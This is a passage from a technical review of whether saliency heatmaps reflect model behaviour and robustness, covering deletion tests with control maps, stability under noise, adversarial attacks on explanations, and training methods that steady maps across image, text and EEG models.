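The main objection is that a photograph with grey squares cut out of it is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the model can't handle the squares, even if it never relied on what they cover. Researchers have proposed several remedies:

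- **Retraining.** The ROAR benchmark (short for "remove and retrain") deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images as well, then trains a new model on them. The gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But the new model may use different evidence from the old one, so the test measures how informative the deleted pixels were, which isn't quite the same as how much the original model relied on them.
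- **Paired images.** If an image has an unedited original, the tester can replace the edited region with the matching pixels from that original.
- **Inpainting.** A generative model can fill the gap with plausible content.

The right replacement for removed pixels depends on the model. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) couldn't use inpainting in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* because their models detect AI-generated images, and inpainting would add the traces those models look for. PIXEL may be an easier case than most, because Rust and colleagues trained it on images with hidden patches.

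### Control maps and two AI-image detectors

Kuturin and colleagues studied photographs attached to product reviews. A marketplace might want to use a heatmap to explain why it rejected a photograph as fake, so the researchers tested whether the heatmaps reflected what their detectors responded to.

The comparison used two detectors, each a small trained classifier on top of the same image encoder, whose weights stayed fixed. The first, called the first-fix detector, was trained after only the generated images had been converted to the file format of the real ones. It learned to recognise the conversion, and detected just 24.7% of generated images in their original format. The second, called the selected detector, was trained on real and generated images that had been given the same final encoding.

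The test compared each method with three control maps that did not use the detector. One consisted of random numbers, one was a blob in the centre, and one traced the edges in the photograph. The test blurred regions in the order each map ranked them and measured the average fall in the detector's score. A method counted as working only if it beat the best control, which for this test was the random map, and the 95% interval for its average advantage lay entirely above zero.

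The results differed sharply between the detectors:

| Detector | Images | Maps that beat the random map |
|---|---|---|
| First-fix | 100 real photographs with an AI edit | 0 of 13 |
| First-fix | 60 fully generated | 2 of 13 |
| Selected | 200 real photographs with an AI edit | 12 of 17 |
| Selected | 60 fully generated | 8 of 17 |

The totals include the centre and edge controls, which never passed. Without them, 12 of the 15 methods passed on edited images with the selected detector. The two passes on the first-fix detector are about as many as chance would produce in 26 tests.

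The first-fix detector classified 96 of the 100 edited images as real, so its score was low and nearly constant across them. A map can't explain much about an output that barely varies. Kuturin and colleagues also stress that failing to beat the random map doesn't prove a method is uninformative. On the first-fix detector, attention rollout had an average advantage of +0.24 on edited images, but the interval ran from −0.04 to +0.56.

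On the selected detector the intervals were much narrower. These are some of the advantages over the random map, with 95% intervals:

| Map | Edited images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | +0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
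| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Centre control | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge control | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

Occlusion blurs one patch at a time and records the fall in the logit. The test also used blur, which gave occlusion an advantage. Rollout came third on both sets of images even without this advantage.

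The choice of blur may greatly affect the test's results. On the first-fix detector, one of Kuturin and colleagues' own methods did worse than the random map under blur, at −0.755, and better under replacement with the average colour, at +2.359. Both intervals included zero and a few images dominated the second average, so this is weak evidence about the method, but it is a reason to be cautious about the test. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the selected detector.

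The control maps did much better at marking the edited region. The edge map's peak fell inside that region in 65% of the 200 edited images, more often than the peak of any other map that could be scored on all of them. For occlusion, the figure was 60.5%. A map can therefore highlight the right object without using the model.

### What the noise scores rewarded

Kuturin and colleagues also measured how much the maps changed under noise, in a separate run on 184 images with a detector they don't name. They made two copies of each image with slight random noise, computed one minus the rank correlation between the clean map and each noisy map, and kept the larger value. A score of 0 means the ranking stayed the same, and 1 means the two rankings were unrelated.

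The control maps scored a perfect 0.00. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored between 0.91 and 1.09, so slight noise reordered their pixels almost at random. Kuturin and colleagues write that the controls' zero "is no virtue". Someone who chose a method by its stability would have picked a map that never used the detector.

A stable map can still reflect the model. In a test on only ten images, attention rollout maps kept a rank correlation above 0.99 with the originals after mild image compression, the highest of the methods measured. Attention rollout also passed the deletion test on the selected detector. Integrated Gradients passed the same test, even though its ranking was very unstable in the noise run.

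Rollout has a more basic limitation as evidence of robustness because it uses the encoder's attention but not the classifier on top. The two detectors share an encoder, so rollout should produce the same map for both on any given photograph, and comparing the maps could not have revealed that the detectors differ in robustness. When Kuturin and colleagues gave 3,000 files eight different compression histories, 59.0% of the images changed class under at least one history on the first-fix detector, compared with 33.0% on the selected one.

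When Kuturin and colleagues tried Chefer's method on the first-fix detector, all 100 relevancy heatmaps came out blank. The software returned a copy of the attention weights that the final output didn't depend on, so the gradients the method needs were missing in all 24 layers. The problem was in the software, not the method, and they caught it because their code rejects blank maps. Without that check, the maps for clean and noisy inputs would have matched perfectly, which could have been mistaken for robustness.

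### Steady maps that are nearly flat

The benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026, which covered seven transformers and one convolutional network, suggests one reason why some maps are so stable. Besides measuring how much each map moved under small input changes, they scored how concentrated it was. A low concentration score means that the map spreads its colour almost evenly. For ViT-B/16, the only one of the eight models on which they could run rollout, the scores included:

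| Method | Change under small input changes | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| RISE | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| AttnLRP | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.94 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.18 | 0.59 |

RISE averages many random masks, giving more weight to those that leave the model's score high. The three steadiest of the 13 methods also had the flattest maps. A nearly flat map has little pattern for noise to disturb. The concentration scores depend partly on the resolution of the maps, so the exact order isn't very reliable.

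An unstable map doesn't necessarily come from an unstable model, as the other end of the table shows. Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 on ViT-B/16 but only 0.19 on ResNet-50, the convolutional network. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the method's formula, which divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. When they repeated the measurement on 100 images, the median was about 2, but one image reached 523. A figure that included that image would suggest a serious problem with the model, although the division is the more likely cause.

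They were less successful at ranking the methods by faithfulness. They used faithfulness correlation, a standard measure computed by repeatedly altering a random set of pixels and checking whether the change in output matches the sum of those pixels' scores in the map. The averages for all methods and models lay between −0.072 and +0.085, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test showed no reliable difference between methods (p = 0.57). Each set contained 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, which may be too few to affect the output much. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

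### Rewarding both stability and change

Since stability alone favours empty maps, a better score would also require the map to change when it ought to. Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, propose a score with two parts, both of which use SSIM to compare maps:

- **Consistency** is the average similarity of the two maps when a change to the image leaves the prediction the same. If the change moves or flips the image, they first undo it on the map.
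- **Sensitivity** is one minus the average similarity when the prediction changes, either because the image changed or because they replaced the model with a version from earlier in its training.

They use earlier versions of the model because they doubt that anyone can say how a map should respond to artificially scrambled weights. Users do encounter half-trained networks.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

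COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity).

COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity. A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A map with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores 0.64. An ordinary average would give the constant map 0.5, so the harmonic mean suits this purpose better.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on convolutional networks and transformers, using five image datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score, 64.7%, followed by a blur-based version of Integrated Gradients at 63.2% and ordinary Integrated Gradients at 61.3%. Grad-CAM was also the most consistent, but they note that it colours large areas, which limits how far its maps can change when the model does. On photographs of 200 bird species, where the classes differ in small details, Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50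 fell to 44.0%. Daroya and colleagues didn't test rollout or either of Chefer and colleagues' methods.

COSE is useful for comparing clean and noisy heatmaps because it includes the cases in which noise changed the answer, which most stability scores exclude. But it is based on the assumption that maps and answers should change together, which isn't always true of faithful maps. If a model switches from one informative word in a film review to another but gives the same answer, a faithful map can change, which lowers consistency. A faithful map can also stay much the same when the answer changes from one breed of dog to a similar one, which lowers sensitivity. COSE therefore measures how closely a method's maps track changes in the answer, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the maps are faithful.

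## Experiments that add noise and record both prediction and map

COSE treats noisy inputs whose answer changed separately from those whose answer stayed the same. If the maps are sorted into similar and changed as well, every noisy input falls into one of four cells. Researchers have found examples for each:

| | Similar map | Changed map |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Mild noise on photographs of blood cells | Attacks that alter only the map |
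| **Changed answer** | Attacks that fool the classifier and keep the map normal | Severe noise on photographs of blood cells |

The examples show that all four combinations occur in trained networks as well as in toy models. But a reader who wants to judge robustness from a map also needs to know how often each combination occurs. Suppose someone makes 1,000 noisy inputs for each of two models (the numbers are invented):

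| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, similar map | 720 | 790 |
| Same answer, changed map | 180 | 110 |
| Changed answer, similar map | 80 | 10 |
| Changed answer, changed map | 20 | 90 |

Noise flips 10% of predictions in both model A and model B, and in both models 80% of the maps stay similar after noise is added. In model A, the flip rate is 10% whether or not the map changes, so a changed map gives no warning of a flip. In model B, the flip rate is about 1% when the map stays similar and 45% when it changes. A study that reports only the average flip rate and average map similarity would show the same results for both models.

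### The map changes but the answer does not

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks on the map. For each photograph, they searched for a change too small to notice that altered the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. One version dimmed the map's brightest pixels, another moved its centre of mass, and a third shifted relevance into a region they had chosen. They scaled every map to sum to one, so brightening or darkening the whole map did not count as a change.

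Their main test used 512 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that compares the input with a reference image. All three methods gave very different maps for images that looked the same and kept their predicted label. In the printed examples, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255, yet the highlighting shifted to features that a person would not consider important.

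Ghorbani and colleagues worry about cases such as a doctor using a map to decide where to take a biopsy. A classifier could be right about two nearly identical images of a tumour while their maps highlight different tissue, so the explanation may not be robust even when the prediction is.

The experiment can't show how often predictions stay the same under noise, because the search rejected every altered image whose predicted label had changed. It also looked for the worst change, which random noise would rarely produce. Still, slight random noise was enough to scramble Integrated Gradients maps in Kuturin and colleagues' test.

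Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the shape of the function a network computes. In many networks, this function consists of a huge number of nearly linear pieces, and the gradient changes abruptly where two pieces meet. For the function max(x₁, x₂), moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but leaves the output at 1.01. A tiny change to an image near such a join can produce a very different map, even if the image is far from the boundary between two classes.

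Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, made the map of an image resemble a picture of their choice while barely changing the network's output. They traced the problem to curvature, or how quickly the slopes change from one input to the next. Replacing the sharp bends in the network's activation functions with rounded ones made the maps harder to manipulate.

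These attacks don't necessarily work on relevancy heatmaps of transformers. Many transformers already use smooth activation functions, and a GAE map has one score per patch instead of one per pixel, so an attacker has fewer scores to rearrange. But GAE multiplies by gradients, and the method doesn't limit how fast those gradients change with the input. Tests with ordinary noise have since shown that gradient-based maps of transformers can also change considerably, at least for text.

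### The answer changes but the map does not

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, studied adversarial patches, small squares that make a classifier mislabel any picture they appear in. Grad-CAM usually highlights such a patch, which reveals the attack. Subramanya and colleagues produced patches that still changed the label but that Grad-CAM did not highlight.

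In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) altered whole images so that a classifier mislabelled them while their maps still looked like those of the originals. The attack worked on several types of map. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the maps capturing only part of what drives the classifier, so an attack can change the label without changing the map.

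Someone who relied on the map to catch wrong answers would miss all of these cases, because the map looks normal. But these are worst cases, and only experiments with ordinary noise can show how often such noise produces a wrong answer while leaving the map unchanged.

### Blood cells under noise and blur

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained four networks to detect malaria in photographs of single blood cells. Three were convolutional (ResNet-18, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0) and one was a transformer (ViT-B/16). All four were about 96% accurate on clean images. To test robustness, Kanamugire and Djoumessi drew 50 infected and 50 healthy cells that the models had classified correctly, then added noise or blur at six strengths. Accuracy therefore starts at 100% by construction, and guessing would score 50%. Some of the results, in percent, were:

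| Damage | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-B0 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise, rate 0.05 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, rate 0.30 | 92 | 94 | 63 | 73 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.50 | 73 | 70 | 51 | 57 |
| Strongest blur | 91 | 89 | 83 | 87 |

With only 100 images, even a perfect score leaves room for a failure rate of up to 3%.

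The rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps of clean and damaged images stayed above 0.9 under mild damage and fell as the damage grew. At σ = 0.05, the maps still highlighted the original region, though more faintly and over a wider area. At σ = 0.50, the highlighting had moved substantially away from that region.

The EfficientNet results give the best support for using map stability to judge robustness. EfficientNet had the least stable maps overall and lost the most accuracy under the strongest setting of each kind of damage. Its maps changed less under severe blur than under either kind of severe noise, and its accuracy was higher under blur (83%) than under noise (63% and 51%).

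ResNet-18 fits the pattern less well. Kanamugire and Djoumessi report that only its maps did not deteriorate under moderate Gaussian noise. If σ = 0.10 counts as moderate, ResNet-18 had the steadiest maps at that level but the lowest accuracy, while EfficientNet had less stable maps and the highest accuracy. The accuracy gap of eight images in 100 isn't conclusive, but it is a reason for caution about ranking models by map stability.

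The paper describes the relationship between map stability and performance in two ways. According to the results section, map stability closely follows the model's confidence and deteriorates alongside its performance. The discussion stresses that maps deteriorate while accuracy often holds. Both may be true at different strengths of noise, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient between map change and accuracy loss to settle the matter. It presents accuracy and map stability as separate curves, so readers can't check whether the images whose maps changed were the ones the model got wrong. The networks could therefore resemble either model A or model B in the invented example.

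A measure that follows confidence also may not follow accuracy. Kanamugire and Djoumessi conclude that confidence drops before accuracy does, which would make falling confidence a useful early warning. That holds for mild salt-and-pepper noise. At a rate of 0.05, EfficientNet still got every image right, while its average confidence fell from 0.965 to 0.870. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, however, ResNet-18 lost 27 points of accuracy but only 12 points of confidence.

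The confidence figures also don't fit the paper's definition of confidence as the probability a model gives to the correct class. For ViT-B/16 at σ = 0.50, the paper lists an accuracy of 57% and an average confidence of 0.826. In a task with two classes, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5 whenever the model is wrong, so the average can't exceed 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.785. The figures probably show confidence in whichever class the model predicted. If so, the transformer was about 83% confident on average, with accuracy only slightly better than guessing.

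A figure much like PIXEL's shows the same transformer's Grad-CAM map for an infected cell. The map concentrates on the parasite's chromatin dot, a small dark spot, and the paper says this focus "remains stable" under disturbances such as Gaussian noise. But the transformer misclassified 43 of the 100 cells at the strongest Gaussian noise setting, so the figure could lead a reader to overestimate its robustness.

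Kanamugire and Djoumessi advise clinics not to use heatmaps as a second check on poor images. They suggest sending an image to a human instead when the model's confidence is low or the measured noise level is high.

### Typing errors, synonyms and masked words

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) made the broadest comparison for text in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*. They tested five transformer language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on two sentiment datasets and one hate-speech dataset. They added seven kinds of noise to between 5% and 95% of the words, only at test time. Some were realistic, such as synonyms and typos from hitting a neighbouring key. Others were harsher, such as replacing a word with a mask token or writing it in "leetspeak", which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols. Leetspeak is the closest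 to the look-alike characters in the PIXEL figure.

Every kind of noise lowered accuracy, but synonyms and typos usually lowered it less than leetspeak and masking did. Noise in words that human annotators had marked as important lowered accuracy more than noise in random words.

Marjanović and colleagues measured map stability as the Pearson correlation between the word scores of the clean text and those of the same text with 5% of its words altered. For three of the four gradient-based methods they compared (Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation), leetspeak changed the maps more than synonyms did, in line with its larger effect on accuracy. The pattern also appeared within single models. Masking especially hurt ELECTRA's accuracy on one of the sentiment datasets, and it also changed ELECTRA's maps more than other noise did. Maps were less stable overall on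 the hate-speech data, where the models were less accurate even without noise.

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that an unstable map can be a sign of an unstable model when no labels are available to measure accuracy. They add that checking the map may help when the model's uncertainty doesn't signal a drop in accuracy. For example, leetspeak sharply reduced BERT's accuracy but raised its uncertainty little or not at all.

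This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to judge robustness from maps, but it has several weaknesses:

- It compares kinds of noise, not individual inputs. Leetspeak can disturb both maps and answers more than synonyms do even if the sentences with changed maps are no more likely to have changed answers. The paper's main results also show the link as a pattern across charts, without a coefficient.
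- Suitable synonyms existed for only about 16% of words in one sentiment dataset and 18% in the other. If the program left a sentence unaltered because it found no synonym, both the map and the answer would stay the same, which would produce part of the pattern on its own.
- An alteration of 5% is tiny for short texts. The paper's example sentence has 13 words, and 5% of 13 is less than one word.
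- The results that the paper shows in most detail come from a test set of 62 sentences.

SmoothGrad, the fourth method, was the most stable for GPT-2 and was generally stable under noise. But its stability across kinds of noise did not match the pattern of accuracy losses. Marjanović and colleagues attribute its stability to the averaging built into the method, so its maps could stay stable under noise that seriously harmed the predictions.

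The study instead reports correlations between the model's uncertainty and how well the map agrees with the words human annotators marked. With noisy text included, the coefficients ranged from −0.38 to +0.45 depending on the model, method and dataset. On two of the three datasets the correlation was positive, meaning that maps tended to agree better with the annotators when the model was less certain. The coefficients cover only correctly classified texts, so they can't show what maps look like when noise has caused an error.

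Marjanović and colleagues would have liked to include the model PIXEL. They expect leetspeak would hurt it less than it hurts token-based models, and synonyms might hurt it more. They also warn that saliency maps would be hard to compare across such different types of model.

### Brain recordings that keep their pattern and lose their accuracy

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026), a different paper with the same main title as the malaria study, tested large pre-trained EEG models under noise and mapped which electrodes mattered. For the two most accurate models, REVE and NeuroRVQ, it compared maps made with and without noise on four tasks, using recordings from 14 to 103 people per task. REVE's maps come from AttnLRP, and NeuroRVQ's from gradient times input.

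Their strongest noise in this comparison was about three times as powerful as the signal. Subtracting the reported losses from clean accuracy gives these results, in percent:

| Task | Guessing | REVE, clean to noisy | NeuroRVQ, clean to noisy | Maps under strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a movement | 25 | 69.4 to 29.8 | 68.9 to 25.9 | More diffuse, but still centred |
| Imagining a movement | 50 | 82.9 to 58.5 | 80.9 to 59.6 | More diffuse, with new colour at the front |
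| Spotting a visual target | 50 | 82.6 to 59.6 | 83.8 to 54.3 | Still focused at the back of the head |
| Eyes open or closed | 50 | 79.9 to 65.4 | 86.1 to 79.8 | Little change |

In the visual task, the most striking case, the maps still focus on the back of the head, where visual areas lie, although NeuroRVQ is only about four points better than guessing. Someone who saw only the maps would probably conclude that noise had done little damage.

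Širca and colleagues note a reason for caution about their maps, which show only trials that the model classified correctly and with confidence in the top quarter for that level of noise. On the movement task, NeuroRVQ's accuracy under strong noise is about 26%. If its confidence under that noise were unrelated to whether it was right, the filter would keep roughly 6% of the trials. The clean and noisy maps may therefore come from different trials, and the noisy map comes from those in which the signal survived best.

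The filter also removes every wrong answer, so the figure doesn't show whether maps change when predictions fail. Širca and colleagues leave that question for future work. They compared the maps by eye, without a similarity score, so they too couldn't correlate changes in the maps with the loss of accuracy.

The same paper also maps raw attention in each layer. Under the strongest noise, REVE's attention became almost uniform across the scalp, while NeuroRVQ's was more stable. Yet the two models were about equally robust. Averaged over these four tasks, REVE lost 25.4 points of accuracy and NeuroRVQ lost 25.0.

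Sharper maps did not indicate greater robustness either. BrainOmni, another of the models, had the most diffuse maps on clean data but was the most robust to added noise, losing an average of 6.3 points over eight tasks, while the others lost between 11.9 and 20.1. But when Širca and colleagues set a random half of the electrodes to zero, BrainOmni lost more accuracy than any other model.

### Smoothing that steadies both the map and the answer

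Another approach is to design a system to keep both the prediction and the highest-scoring regions of the map stable when someone alters the input slightly. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu et al., 2024) proposes denoised diffusion smoothing for this purpose. The method adds Gaussian noise to an image, cleans it up with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images), and passes the result to the transformer.

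The mathematics of averaging over noise shows why this can work. Take two images a distance d apart and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of each. The two clouds of noisy images overlap, and the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between them by at most

2Φ(d / (2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the Gaussian probability used earlier. For d = 0.5 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.20. Doubling the noise to σ = 2 lowers it to 0.10. The bound applies to the average probability of a class, and it applies equally to the average score of a patch, if each map is scaled to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. Cleaning up the noisy images doesn't weaken the bound, because the clean-up step treats both clouds in the same way. It matters for accuracy, since a transformer trained on ordinary photographs would otherwise struggle with the noise.

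Smoothing gives the map and the prediction a shared source of stability that a plain network lacks. But the bound holds for any averaged map, even one made without using the model, and it doesn't depend on how robust the original transformer is. A model that fails on most noisy images could therefore still have stable maps after smoothing.

The limit on how much the class probability can change also guarantees a stable prediction only if the top class has a large enough lead. With two classes and a limit of 0.20, an average probability of 0.75 can fall no lower than 0.55, so the predicted class stays the same. An average of 0.65 could fall to 0.45, which would change the prediction.

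### Answers that hold while the embedding moves

Like heatmaps, a model's internal vectors (embeddings) can reveal changes when its answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (February 2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues measured how far a model's embeddings moved when they altered an image. Most of their results come from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on a multiple-choice test called SEEDBench. They ran the test four times, each with a different set of 3,500 images, and made about 24 altered copies of each image. Some copies were shifted, cropped, resized or rotated. Others had text printed on them, such as a statement that a particular answer was correct.

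The model's answer changed on 7.9% of the altered copies, but 37.6% of the images had at least one copy on which it changed. If each copy had an independent 7.9% chance of changing the answer, about 86% of images would have had at least one change. The changes are therefore concentrated in a minority of images, which a check of two or three examples could easily miss.

Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. In one set of 3,500 images, excluding the printed text, 2,136 copies went from right to wrong and 1,809 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, although these changes affected more than 5% of the copies.

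To measure drift, Wani and colleagues computed the distance between the embeddings of the original and the altered copy, and compared it with the average distance between unrelated images:

| Alteration | Copies that changed the answer | Drift, as a share of the distance between unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Resizing | 7.9% | 4.8% |
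| Resizing and padding | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Printed text | 19.2% | 77.7% |

Printed text moved the embeddings, on average, almost as far as swapping the image for an unrelated one, yet the answer stayed the same for about four in five of those copies. The copies whose answer changed can't account for all of this movement. If only they had moved, they would have had to move about four times the distance between unrelated images to produce that average.

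The large drift is specific to the printed text, which is hardly input noise in the ordinary sense. Wani and colleagues describe the text as a form of prompt injection, meaning an instruction inserted into the input. Random letters in the same boxes changed 6.4% of answers, and empty boxes changed 4.3%. The drift figures also come from embeddings of the model's free-form answers, so part of the drift may reflect different wording. But the printed text also caused the largest drift in embeddings taken before the model began to answer.

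The six kinds of alteration rank in exactly the same order by drift as by flip rate. This is a closer match than the malaria, text and EEG studies report for heatmaps, but six averages can't show whether drift predicts which images flip.

Larger models did not reliably give more stable answers. The 4B version of Qwen3-VL answered 65.4% of the original questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for the 2B version, but at least one alteration changed the 4B version's answer for 47.6% of the images. The larger versions of LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 were also more accurate than the smaller ones but more likely to change their answers.

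Wani and colleagues measured embeddings, not heatmaps, and one can't be inferred from the other. An embedding could change a lot while attention stayed on the same patches, or stay the same while the model drew the same information from different patches. Relevancy heatmaps for the same images would let researchers fill in all four cells of the table. At a flip rate of 7.9%, the roughly 84,000 altered copies from a single set of 3,500 images would yield about 6,600 changed answers, enough to measure how often the map changes along with the answer.

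## Experiments that change the model

The experiments so far altered the inputs to finished models. Others have altered the model itself, either by training networks to be robust and then examining their maps, or by training networks to produce particular maps and then measuring their robustness. If robustness and the maps have a common cause, changing one should often change the other. These experiments are the best evidence of a link, although only one uses relevancy heatmaps.

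### Robust training steadies gradient maps

Adversarial training makes a small change to each training image, chosen to sharply increase the model's error, and trains the model on the altered image. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared two ordinary convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with versions trained to withstand such changes. On clean photographs, the robust ResNet-50 was 56.3% accurate, against 75.6% for the ordinary version, and the robust GoogLeNet was 50.9% accurate, against 68.9%. Bansal and colleagues compared the networks' heatmaps on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

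The plain gradient maps of the ordinary networks looked like static, while those of the robust networks showed the outline of the object. Bansal and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to each photograph and compared the maps made before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the robust networks. Since a rank correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, which means the noise had reordered the pixels in their maps almost completely. The robust networks' maps were also more similar by two other measures.

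But a different map-making method can produce some of the same effect without making the network any more robust. SmoothGrad made the ordinary ResNet-50's maps up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's plain gradient maps. Guided backpropagation raised the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377, a factor of almost 1.6. Bansal and colleagues summarise these increases as a factor of about 1.5 and warn that such denoising can mislead users.

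### Why robust networks have image-like gradients

In 2019, Etmann and colleagues linked robustness to the alignment between an image and its gradient. The link is exact for a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, which chooses a class by the sign of w·x. The distance from an image x to the nearest input with a different answer is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. Take the image (3, 4), which has length 5. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a safe distance of 3. A gradient of (0.6, 0.8), which is a scaled copy of the image, gives a safe distance of 5, the largest possible. In this model, the most robust gradient map looks exactly like the image.

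This is a rare case in which a single normalised map shows how robust an answer is, because the length of w cancels out. If the classifier has a constant term, the map no longer shows this. For example, subtracting 4.9 from the score leaves the gradient at (0.6, 0.8) but reduces the safe distance from 5 to 0.1.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed a broader explanation in 2023. Some changes to a natural image produce another natural image, for example by lengthening a dog's ears, while others add static that no natural image contains. If a network is much less sensitive to static than to natural changes, its gradient must point mostly along natural changes, so the heatmap looks like part of an image.

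That explanation concerns only the ratio between two sensitivities, so a network ten times as sensitive to both kinds of change would have the same normalised map.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse the stability of the map instead of its appearance. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), they show that a change δ in the input alters the gradient map by at most

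max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖δ‖.

The score changes by at most max|H′| · ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖. This limit and the map's limit both shrink when the weights do, so one training method can make both the map and the score more stable. The model's answer becomes more robust to noise only if the margin doesn't shrink just as fast. Only the map's limit depends on how sharply H bends, so training can also improve the stability of one without the other.

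### Steadier maps in networks that still fail

Bhusal and colleagues tested this on three image collections: FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). They trained each convolutional network in three ways. The third combined adversarial training with a block that blurs the network's internal feature grids and adds the result back to the originals. Accuracy in percent was:

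| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, clean | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| FMNIST, attacked | 9.5 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 4.8 | 54.3 | 53.9 |
| ImageNette, clean | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| ImageNette, attacked | 1.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

They then added Gaussian noise to 1,000 test images, kept the noisy copies whose predictions hadn't changed, and used SSIM to compare their heatmaps with those of the original images. Adversarial training made the maps steadier on all three datasets, and smoothing made them steadier still. Smoothing helped most on ImageNette, where the smoothed network still misclassified 86.5% of attacked images and had lost almost 30 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. The maps were tested with Gaussian noise and the 86.5% error rate was measured under attack, so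 the two results don't directly contradict each other. They do show that a network can produce much steadier maps under one kind of noise and still have little resistance to another.

However, adversarial training worsened a second measure of stability on all three datasets, for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. This measure, relative output stability, is one of the refinements that Agarwal and colleagues proposed. It compares the change in the heatmap with the change in the logits, and lower values are better. For plain gradients on FMNIST, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and smoothing brought it back down to 11.77.

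Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps of adversarially trained networks can fluctuate even when the logits barely change. Part of the worsening may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Robust training also makes the logits steadier, which raises this ratio. For example, if training cuts the change in the map from 0.4 to 0.2 and the change in the logits from 0.8 to 0.2, both are steadier, but the ratio doubles from 0.5 to 1. Whether adversarial training appears to improve map stability therefore depends on the measure.

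### Training a relevancy heatmap to stay on the object

In the reverse experiment, researchers change the map and measure the effect on robustness. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf did this with GAE in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022). They wanted to stop image transformers from relying on backgrounds, which can lead a model to classify a lemon on grass as a golf ball.

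They fine-tuned seven pre-trained models, each on just 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Every photograph came with a mask that separated the object from the background. The training loss had three parts:

- **Background loss.** The mean squared relevance on the background, which pushes those scores towards 0.
- **Foreground loss.** The mean squared difference between 1 and the relevance on the object, which pushes those scores towards 1.
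- **Classification loss.** A term that raises the model's confidence in the class it already predicts.

The three parts had final weights of 1.6, 0.24 and 0.2. Chefer and colleagues kept the foreground weight low because a model should be free to focus on the informative parts of an object.

The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Test images | Masks drawn by people | Masks made automatically |
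|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same kind) | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that defeat ordinary classifiers) | +5.8 | +6.1 |
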